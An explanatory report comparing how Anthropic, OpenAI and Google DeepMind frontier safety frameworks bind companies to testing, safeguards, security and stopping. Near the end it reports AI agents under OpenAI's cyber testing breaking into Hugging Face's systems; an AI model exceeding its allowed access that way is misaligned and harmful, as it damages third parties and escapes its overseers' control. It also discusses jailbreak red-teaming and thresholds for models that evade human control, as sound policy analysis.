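# How AI safety frameworks decide which precautions are mandatory and which are optional

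## What a safety framework is and how strongly its clauses bind

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe dangers and respond to what it finds. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any AI can do at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The dangers that recur across companies are help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over the work of building better AI. Companies mostly handle lesser harms, such as bias or false answers, in other policies.

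The precautions in AI safety frameworks include testing, safeguards, security, disclosure, delay and stopping altogether. Companies do not bind themselves to all of them equally. A framework usually mixes promises, conditional promises, hopes, examples and advice to the rest of the industry, sometimes within one paragraph.

### Where the frameworks came from

The first framework took effect on September 19, 2023, when Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. It modelled the policy loosely on the US biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. Each "AI Safety Level" paired a description of dangerous abilities with the security a company needs to store such a model and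 the safeguards it needs to release one. Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them before it could follow the safety procedures for their level. It expected the requirements for the next level up to be "difficult, binding constraints".

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The idea spread beyond these three that same month, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu. Four more companies joined later.

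In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The signatories' strongest commitment was, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring a risk back below their thresholds.

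That sentence is firmly worded, but applying it depends on the signatory's own judgment at nearly every point. The signatory sets the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The commitments are voluntary, and breaking them carries no penalty.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, also lists signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework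 for AI that runs on its devices. Twelve is still the best available count, though it is a year old. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine developers, still urged Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) to publish a full framework.

Companies often rewrite their safety frameworks, so a quotation needs a version number. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the RSP. A company page last updated on December 2, 2026, listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current and described the RSP as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI has been rewriting it since at least August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

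### What the frameworks have in common

Most frameworks work in the same basic way. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Evaluations test how close a model is to the threshold. Safeguards, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers, make misuse or harmful behaviour less likely once the model is in use. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Governance rules set out who makes the decisions, who oversees them and how the company changes the policy.

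METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* breaks this mechanism into nine elements. The latest edition, from December 2025, counts how many of the twelve frameworks contain each element.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for stronger precautions | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
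| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse of the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company would hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When the company must run its tests | 9 |
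| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the framework | 12 |

The elements missing from some frameworks matter more than the ones they share. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, so those frameworks don't specify a level of ability at which stronger precautions begin. The least common element is elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI, for example, tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, and gives them the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. A company that tests less thoroughly can fail to notice that its model has crossed a threshold, and then none of the precautions that depend on that threshold will start.

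METR counted which elements each framework contains, giving a weak clause the same weight as a strong one. For accountability and updates, it counted stated intentions. The count also predates some large changes. METR used version 2.2 of the RSP, which Anthropic rewrote from scratch in February 2026, and in July the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. METR's figure of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development is therefore best read as the number that had some such wording in late 2025. Judging how much that wording obliges a company to do requires a closer reading of individual clauses.

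### Five grades of clause

A hard commitment is a statement that the company will do something, with no condition about rivals or feasibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is Anthropic's public account of the dangers its models pose and its reasons for going ahead despite them. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has kept this commitment by looking at the reports' publication dates.

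A clause written in the present tense can be just as binding. OpenAI writes, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimized the risks that come with them. (High is the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds. At the upper one, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.) The clause applies only when a model reaches the threshold, but that condition is a fact about OpenAI's own model and doesn't weaken the promise. The weakness is the word "sufficiently", which lets OpenAI judge how far it must reduce the risk before release. A clause can be both binding and vague, and in these documents the most demanding clauses often are.

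A conditional commitment applies only if a named condition holds, typically one about rivals, feasibility or the company's own view of what the case needs. OpenAI writes that "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models", but earlier in the same sentence it limits this to deployments that it deems to warrant deeper testing. OpenAI could therefore release a model with no outside evaluation and still keep its commitment, as long as it had judged that the case did not call for one. A reader who looked only at the verb "will" would miss this and grade the commitment as highly as the Risk Report. Anthropic's promises to delay development under certain competitive circumstances are also conditional.

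A public goal is a target that the company announces and reports on but does not bind itself to reach. Anthropic keeps these targets in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them in the RSP as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives one such goal, set in February 2026. The company aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) in-house as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting them. It set a target date of January 1, 2027, expressed "moderate confidence", and completed the goal on October 6, 2026.

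This goal shows that the verb in a clause can mislead readers about how strongly the clause binds. The sentence that set the goal began "We will establish", as a hard commitment would. The RSP's table of company plans lists nearly the same item under "We will", with a footnote explaining that the column only summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents. A reader has to trace the item back to the Roadmap to learn that Anthropic could have missed the goal without breaking a promise. Anthropic does commit to maintaining a Roadmap, publishing updates on whether it met its goals, and discussing any failures in its Risk Reports.

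In an industry-wide recommendation, Anthropic writes that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The recommendation uses "a frontier developer should" instead of "we will". Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so it lists its own plans in a separate column.

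The weakest clauses only give examples. OpenAI lists possible safeguards in an appendix, including identity checks on users, automatic blocking of unsafe requests and public contests to find jailbreaks. It adds that the examples "should not be construed as a definitive checklist". OpenAI must still minimize the risk, but it may do so with measures that aren't in the appendix. The same appendix, though titled as illustrative, ends with a list of security practices such as strict access limits and round-the-clock monitoring. OpenAI introduces that list with "We will require the following practices for High capability models", so those practices are better read as required.

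The verb "could" usually gives the company permission to do something. OpenAI writes that it "could adjust" the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, "but only if" it meets three conditions. This permission loosens the hard clause on High models several pages earlier, within the limits set by the conditions, so readers need both passages to understand the full duty.

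A clause that uses "strive" commits the company only to making an effort. Anthropic "will strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals easier simply because it cannot reach them, so it would still have kept its word if it tried to avoid this and failed. A clause that uses "expect" is a forecast. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation on basic chemical and biological weapons, but adds that it cannot make guarantees. If it stopped meeting the recommendation, its prediction would have been wrong, but it would not have broken a promise.

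One sentence in the RSP makes one disclosure mandatory and another optional. If Anthropic confirms a reported policy violation that matters for safety, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice".

### Questions to put to any precaution

A clause's grade determines only part of its value, and six questions cover the rest. Anthropic's promise to have outsiders review its Risk Reports is a fair test of these questions because it does better on some than on others.

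1. What triggers it? Two things together. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which means one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The public version must also leave out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions.
2. What exactly is owed? A full review by at least one outside organisation that has no financial interest in Anthropic and sees the report with only legally necessary redactions. Where the trigger is absent, Anthropic promises merely to "work toward a practice" of such reviews.
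3. How much is enough? The reviewer must address whether the report contains enough information, how sound the reasoning is and where it disagrees. It does not have to approve. A scathing review would fulfil the promise as well as a kind one, and Anthropic does not make the release of a model wait for either.
4. Who decides? Anthropic concludes whether the model is highly capable. Its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, can each find that the redactions are significant. The trust must approve the reviewers, and it can also request a review when the trigger is absent.
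5. What excuses it? Neither cost nor the conduct of rivals. Anthropic can avoid the duty by publishing a fuller report, which would serve much of the same purpose.
6. How could an outsider tell it was done? Anthropic will ask the reviewer to put its findings in a public report, and it discloses that each redaction exists. If no review appears, though, an outsider cannot easily tell a broken promise from a trigger that was never met, since the finding that a model is highly capable is Anthropic's to make.

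## How a danger is selected and a safeguard becomes required

A company makes three decisions before its framework obliges it to apply a safeguard. First, it decides which dangers the framework covers and what level of ability would make each one serious. Second, it finds that one of its models has reached that level. Third, it chooses safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. Because the company makes all three decisions itself, it can leave out a precaution at any stage without breaking a promise.

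### Selecting the dangers

OpenAI publishes the clearest entry test. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives a capability "tracked" status only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example by killing thousands of people.
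4. Net new: without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at that scale or cost using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

A danger must meet all five criteria to be tracked. The High and Critical thresholds, the tests before each major release and the required safeguards apply only to tracked dangers. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It places some other dangers in "Research Categories", for which it promises to study how the harm could come about, improve its measurements and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". Research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so a danger in one of them cannot by itself hold back a release.

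Persuasion and nuclear weapons both had tracked status in version 1 of the framework and lost it in April 2025. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion when the company stopped testing for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail. The most likely are severity and the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A propaganda campaign can do great damage, but it works over weeks or months, opponents can answer it, and it would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to it. Measurability is a weaker reason for exclusion, since OpenAI had been scoring its models on persuasion.

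Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI described its position somewhat differently, arguing that many persuasion risks need solutions at the level of society. It moved its own work on these risks to other policies, including investigations of influence operations and a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

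Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Version 1 of OpenAI's framework had described a Critical level of persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz accepted that society should deal with milder persuasion but argued that no society-wide response could cope with a model like that. He added that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. Since OpenAI wrote the description itself, it should have explained in version 2 why such a model was no longer plausible or its effects no longer severe, but it did not.

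OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research category for a different reason, without arguing that the harm would be too mild. It pointed out that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment, that governments keep the necessary expertise secret, and that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. The physical barriers make the danger less plausible, and the secrecy makes it very hard to measure. If a model showed a meaningful ability to help develop such weapons, OpenAI's listed response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

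Measurability is an awkward condition for tracking a danger, because a danger may be large even when a company's tests can't measure it. Mowshowitz objected to the whole design on similar grounds, since OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named dangers that meet every one of its criteria. In OpenAI's defense, a threshold that nobody can test for would either never trigger anything or trigger whenever someone felt uneasy. OpenAI also says that research categories may mature into tracked ones. Until they do, OpenAI has the weakest duties for the dangers it understands least.

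In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* again lists harmful manipulation as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, so OpenAI has still not named a level of ability at which a safeguard against manipulation becomes required. OpenAI thinks it can best handle this risk by monitoring models after release.

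Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, does include persuasion among its "Critical Capability Levels", which are its thresholds for severe harm. This level, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory, describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so could reasonably cause severe harm. Google DeepMind notes that the harm comes more slowly and that society can defend itself. Much the same observations led OpenAI to leave persuasion out, but Google DeepMind only attaches a lighter duty to it, using them to argue against very expensive security for such models.

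Anthropic lists four dangers in a table in its RSP: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. The policy has no test like OpenAI's for deciding which dangers to include, but Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will document its criteria for choosing which risks to assess. The row on misaligned systems depends on how a model is used as well as its abilities. It applies when people rely heavily on a model and give it wide access to sensitive assets, so Anthropic could cross that threshold by changing how its staff use an existing model.

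| Danger | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Tracked (High) | Critical level, plus a lower tracked level | Threshold |
| Novel biological weapons | Tracked (Critical) | No separate level | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Part of the same levels as biological weapons | No threshold |
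| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Critical level | No threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Critical level (exploratory) | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Two critical levels | Threshold |
| Models that evade human control | Research categories | Tracked level | Threshold |

A company may have safeguards against a danger even where this table is blank. The RSP has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes filters that block risky cyber requests to Fable. (A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model.) Anthropic chose to add those filters and could loosen them without falling short of any threshold in the RSP.

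### Finding that a model has crossed a threshold

Companies write their thresholds in words, so somebody has to decide whether a model's test scores mean that it has reached one. The tests use stand-ins for the real task, because no company can ask a volunteer to build a real biological weapon. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong.

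Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may be at High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by outside experts.

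The score informs the finding, but OpenAI writes that the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group could therefore discount a high score from a test it distrusted, or act on other evidence when the scores were low. More evidence can also change a finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the company at first thought only that its Astra model might reach Critical in cybersecurity, and concluded after further tests that it had.

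Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model may soon reach one. When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind has to assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, but it does not necessarily have to add a safeguard. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks remain acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. In its own summary of the process, Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

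Anthropic's early rules were more rigid. For example, according to the changelog in its current policy, testers had to spend 1% of a model's computing budget on drawing out its abilities, keep a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, and repeat the full assessment every three months. Anthropic dropped these numbers in October 2024, with version 2. From then on, it had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

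That change shifted the burden of proof. Under a fixed test, a model counts as below the threshold until it reaches the set score. If the company instead has to show that the model is safe and cannot, the model in effect counts as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. ASL-3, the third AI Safety Level, is a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, and Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard earlier that month. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. The rule worked as a precautionary rule should, because Anthropic did not wait for proof of danger before acting.

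The *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that OpenAI has similarly treated models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This statement describes past practice and does not commit OpenAI to doing the same in future.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. How strict this test is depends largely on how hard the company tries to rule that out. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the definition is vague and that it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached the level.

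Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no general rule for doubtful cases, which matters most for novel weapons. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can substitute for the rare experts whose skill is now the main barrier to creating a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and asks whether the model would let them do work, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

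In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace specialists. It kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on the previous model. In November it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

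His doubt seems reasonable given what the threshold describes. Nobody can safely run the full test, because it would mean designing a new weapon. The partial tests need judges who know the field, and only a few hundred people have the relevant skill.

In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. In 2026, it was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the higher threshold but still treated the model as below it. The two cases may not be equivalent, since "some uncertainty" could be a much smaller doubt, but Anthropic has not published how much doubt it would now take to treat a model as having crossed a threshold.

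This finding matters less in practice than it seems to. If a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments, but it does not plan to withhold the model.

### Three ways to write the duty

Once a threshold is crossed, a framework can require the developer to apply listed controls, achieve a stated outcome, or make an argument, and Anthropic has tried all three approaches.

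Version 1 of the RSP gave each safety level a list of required controls. An auditor can check each item on such a list, but a company can complete the list and still be unsafe, or spend effort on items that do little good. Anthropic initially committed to protecting ASL-2 models, the level below ASL-3, against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. It later dropped this commitment because it judged that models at that level had not reached dangerous abilities and so did not justify the protection.

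Version 2 replaced much of the detail with required outcomes. Anthropic specified the standard that its ASL-3 safeguards had to reach but left the means open, so that it could change them as its understanding improved. A model on general release had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. For its own staff and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring. Outcomes are harder to check than a list of measures, because whether a model passes red-teaming depends on who attacks it, for how long and with what tools.

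In Version 3, Anthropic prefers to focus on the kind of argument a developer should make and the attackers it should address, because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". For known biological weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For novel weapons, the argument also has to cover well-funded and well-staffed groups. Anthropic describes what each argument will "likely require", such as safeguards that are difficult to jailbreak reliably, but any sufficiently strong argument would be acceptable.

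Anthropic only recommends this standard to the industry. Regardless of what its rivals do, it plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and it names specific measures: filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. So for the danger that its current models pose, the firmest wording in version 3 is closer to the list in version 1 than to the new argument standard.

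OpenAI is also moving towards evidence-based arguments about risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, it added, the documents would amount to safety cases, the kind of argument already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

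### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose safeguards

OpenAI's current duty is to achieve an outcome: its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It first identifies the plausible ways a planned release could lead to that harm, then matches each one to safeguards that exist or that it should build. For each safeguard, it chooses how to measure effectiveness and sets an "efficacy threshold", the result the safeguard must achieve.

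OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users can support three claims. Robustness means that users cannot get dangerous help from the model. Usage monitoring means that OpenAI would catch malicious users before the harm reached an unacceptable scale. Trust-based access means that the people who can use the model would not use it to cause harm. OpenAI considers the risk sufficiently minimized if one or more of these claims deals with every plausible known pathway.

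OpenAI puts all this into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, considering the model's level of ability, the harm that could follow, the evidence on the safeguards, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. If the group is not satisfied, it can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

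The standard that safeguards must meet is hard to find. OpenAI's table of thresholds requires safeguards "meeting High standard" and refers the reader to an appendix for what that means. The appendix, which OpenAI calls illustrative, says that the safeguards should sufficiently minimize the risk, without defining what is sufficient. It gives useful examples of evidence, such as how much effort red-teamers need to succeed and how quickly OpenAI fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, but it sets no threshold for either.

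OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as having "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. The procedure did become more thorough, but Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows these policies, found almost nothing in the framework about the level of assurance that safeguards must provide. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he welcomed the clearer structure but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

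Google DeepMind treats security and misuse safeguards separately. For security it uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This is RAND's second level plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, which protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and level 4 for one that can fully automate it.

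These levels are recommendations to the whole field. Google DeepMind can go ahead with a lower level if it judges its security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also go ahead if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google DeepMind says it may choose specific misuse safeguards when a model reaches a level, based on the threats at that time, rather than fix them in advance. It then develops a set of safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. At a critical level it must also write a safety case. An external release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The GovAI researcher approved of the higher security standard and the clearer process, but noted in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*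 that the company does not specify who makes which decision or who can block a release.

### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at laboratory biology. In a trial with a harmless organism, volunteers with an undergraduate science degree use the model to complete most of the steps for producing a known pathogen. Volunteers who have only a search engine rarely get past the first few.

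All three companies cover this danger, and it is the kind of case that OpenAI's five criteria fit best. A novice with instructions could plausibly cause an outbreak, laboratory trials can measure part of the process, an attack could kill thousands, novices could not have managed it with the tools of 2021, and the deaths would be irreversible.

The thresholds differ in what the company has to compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. These fixed baselines are stricter than comparing each new model with the best one already on the market. Under that comparison, every model would add only a little, and small increases across the industry could add up to more than the threshold without any single model crossing it. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, but for novel ones it suggests a world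 with only the best models of 2023.

The thresholds also cover different parts of the attack. OpenAI's covers creating a weapon. Anthropic's covers making or obtaining a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and then using it. Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds, so the company also has to estimate how likely an attack is. The model in the example probably crosses all three thresholds, but a model that helped only with production would cross OpenAI's most clearly.

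| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Significant help for people with basic training in making or obtaining, and using, catastrophic weapons |
| Owed before public release | Misuse safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Safeguards, a safety case and an internal finding that the remaining risk is acceptable | Misuse protections at least as robust as ASL-3 |
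| Security for the weights | A list of required practices | Security Level 2+, or another level that it judges adequate | ASL-3 controls or equally robust ones |
| Left to the company | The mix of safeguards and how well each must work | The mix of safeguards and how much risk is acceptable | The details of each measure and which topics the filters block |

OpenAI would face the most specific security requirements, because it lists the practices it requires for High models. It could still release the model in very different ways, such as offering it to everyone with strict refusals and filters, or offering a more helpful version only to laboratories whose identity it has checked. Either could count as sufficiently minimizing the risk.

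Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, which OpenAI does not explicitly require. But Google DeepMind also has a "tracked" level, below its critical level for weapons, for models that could help to cause "significant but not severe" harm, and a model at that level needs no safety case. The GovAI researcher pointed out that Google DeepMind does not explain how significant and severe harm differ in practice. If the results of the trial were mixed, the company could place the model at the lower level, and an outsider would have little basis for objecting.

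Anthropic would have the least to decide at the second step, because it has applied ASL-3 protections to models since Opus 4 and plans to keep them. It can still choose how to apply them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar dangerous dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well be compatible with the RSP, because Anthropic's plan concerns how robust its filters are, and a filter that blocks fewer harmless questions can be just as hard to jailbreak. But the change was large, and a reader could not have determined beforehand from the RSP's wording whether Anthropic could make it.

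Anthropic also varies the safeguards by customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells a single model in two forms. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The ASL-3 protections allow this because they include filter exemptions for trusted users.

For this danger, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind requires its misuse safeguards for internal use. OpenAI requires them before external deployment, and Google DeepMind states that its requirement does not cover internal deployment or further development. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. A company could therefore use the model in the example internally for months before it had to add any of the filters that the public version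 would need.

### Whether outsiders can check a flexible standard

Anthropic's experience supports flexible standards. The company found that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger stronger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The three-month testing schedule also led its teams to run tests frequently when they could have been improving them.

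OpenAI gave up a simple rule for a related reason. Under version 1, it repeated its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, and could release the model only if the risk score was then medium or lower. An outsider could have followed that rule easily, but OpenAI now calls the method "flawed". A low score might show only that the model refused the testers' questions, and the main concern is an attacker who knows how to get around refusals.

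It is very hard to show that a company has fallen short when it decides for itself what counts as sufficient, acceptable or strong. Google DeepMind says that its mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", but honest people could disagree widely about where that balance lies. Anthropic's own policy admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Anthropic would prefer third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to decide which developers must make arguments about risk and whether those arguments are adequate.

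Flexible wording also makes it harder to notice when a company lowers its standards. When Anthropic stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, it had to delete an item from a list, and the changelog recorded the deletion. But a company can accept a weaker argument than it would have accepted last year without changing the text of its framework.

OpenAI could fix much of this without going back to lists. It already sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and it could publish the main thresholds before testing begins, such as how many hours a filter must withstand expert attackers. OpenAI could then replace the filter whenever it liked, and outsiders would still know what counted as failure. Some details might help attackers and would have to stay private, but the required number of hours probably would not.

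Anthropic plans to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it trained on written rules about which requests to allow and which to block. This sets a fixed minimum but leaves Anthropic free to change the technology. Outsiders would still need Anthropic's help to compare the old filters with the new ones. As attackers improve, a filter that only matches the original will also stop fewer of them than the original did when it was new.

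## What the frameworks say about stopping

A company may find that a model has crossed a threshold before the safeguards for it are ready. A stopping condition is the clause that says what must then halt, and what must be true before it resumes. A complete one has five parts:

- a trigger, meaning the finding that brings the clause into force
- the activity that stops, which may be training, internal use or release
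- a test for resuming
- a named person or body that decides
- a rule on whether the conduct of rivals can lift the stop

Few clauses have all five elements. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR quotes Microsoft's promise to pause "development and deployment" if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". The clause includes a trigger, two activities to pause and a loose test for resuming. Microsoft doesn't say in it who decides, or whether it would keep the pause if a competitor continued, so it has not promised to pause regardless of what rivals do.

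### Why a halt to release is not enough

Some dangers begin as soon as a model exists, even if the company never releases it. For example, a thief can copy its weights. METR therefore considers it hazardous to keep training a model with dangerous abilities when the company can't protect it from theft.

A company's own staff can misuse a model too, often through internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public version. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

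The model itself can also do harm before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model involved was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so no rule about release could have prevented the breach. Soon afterwards, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

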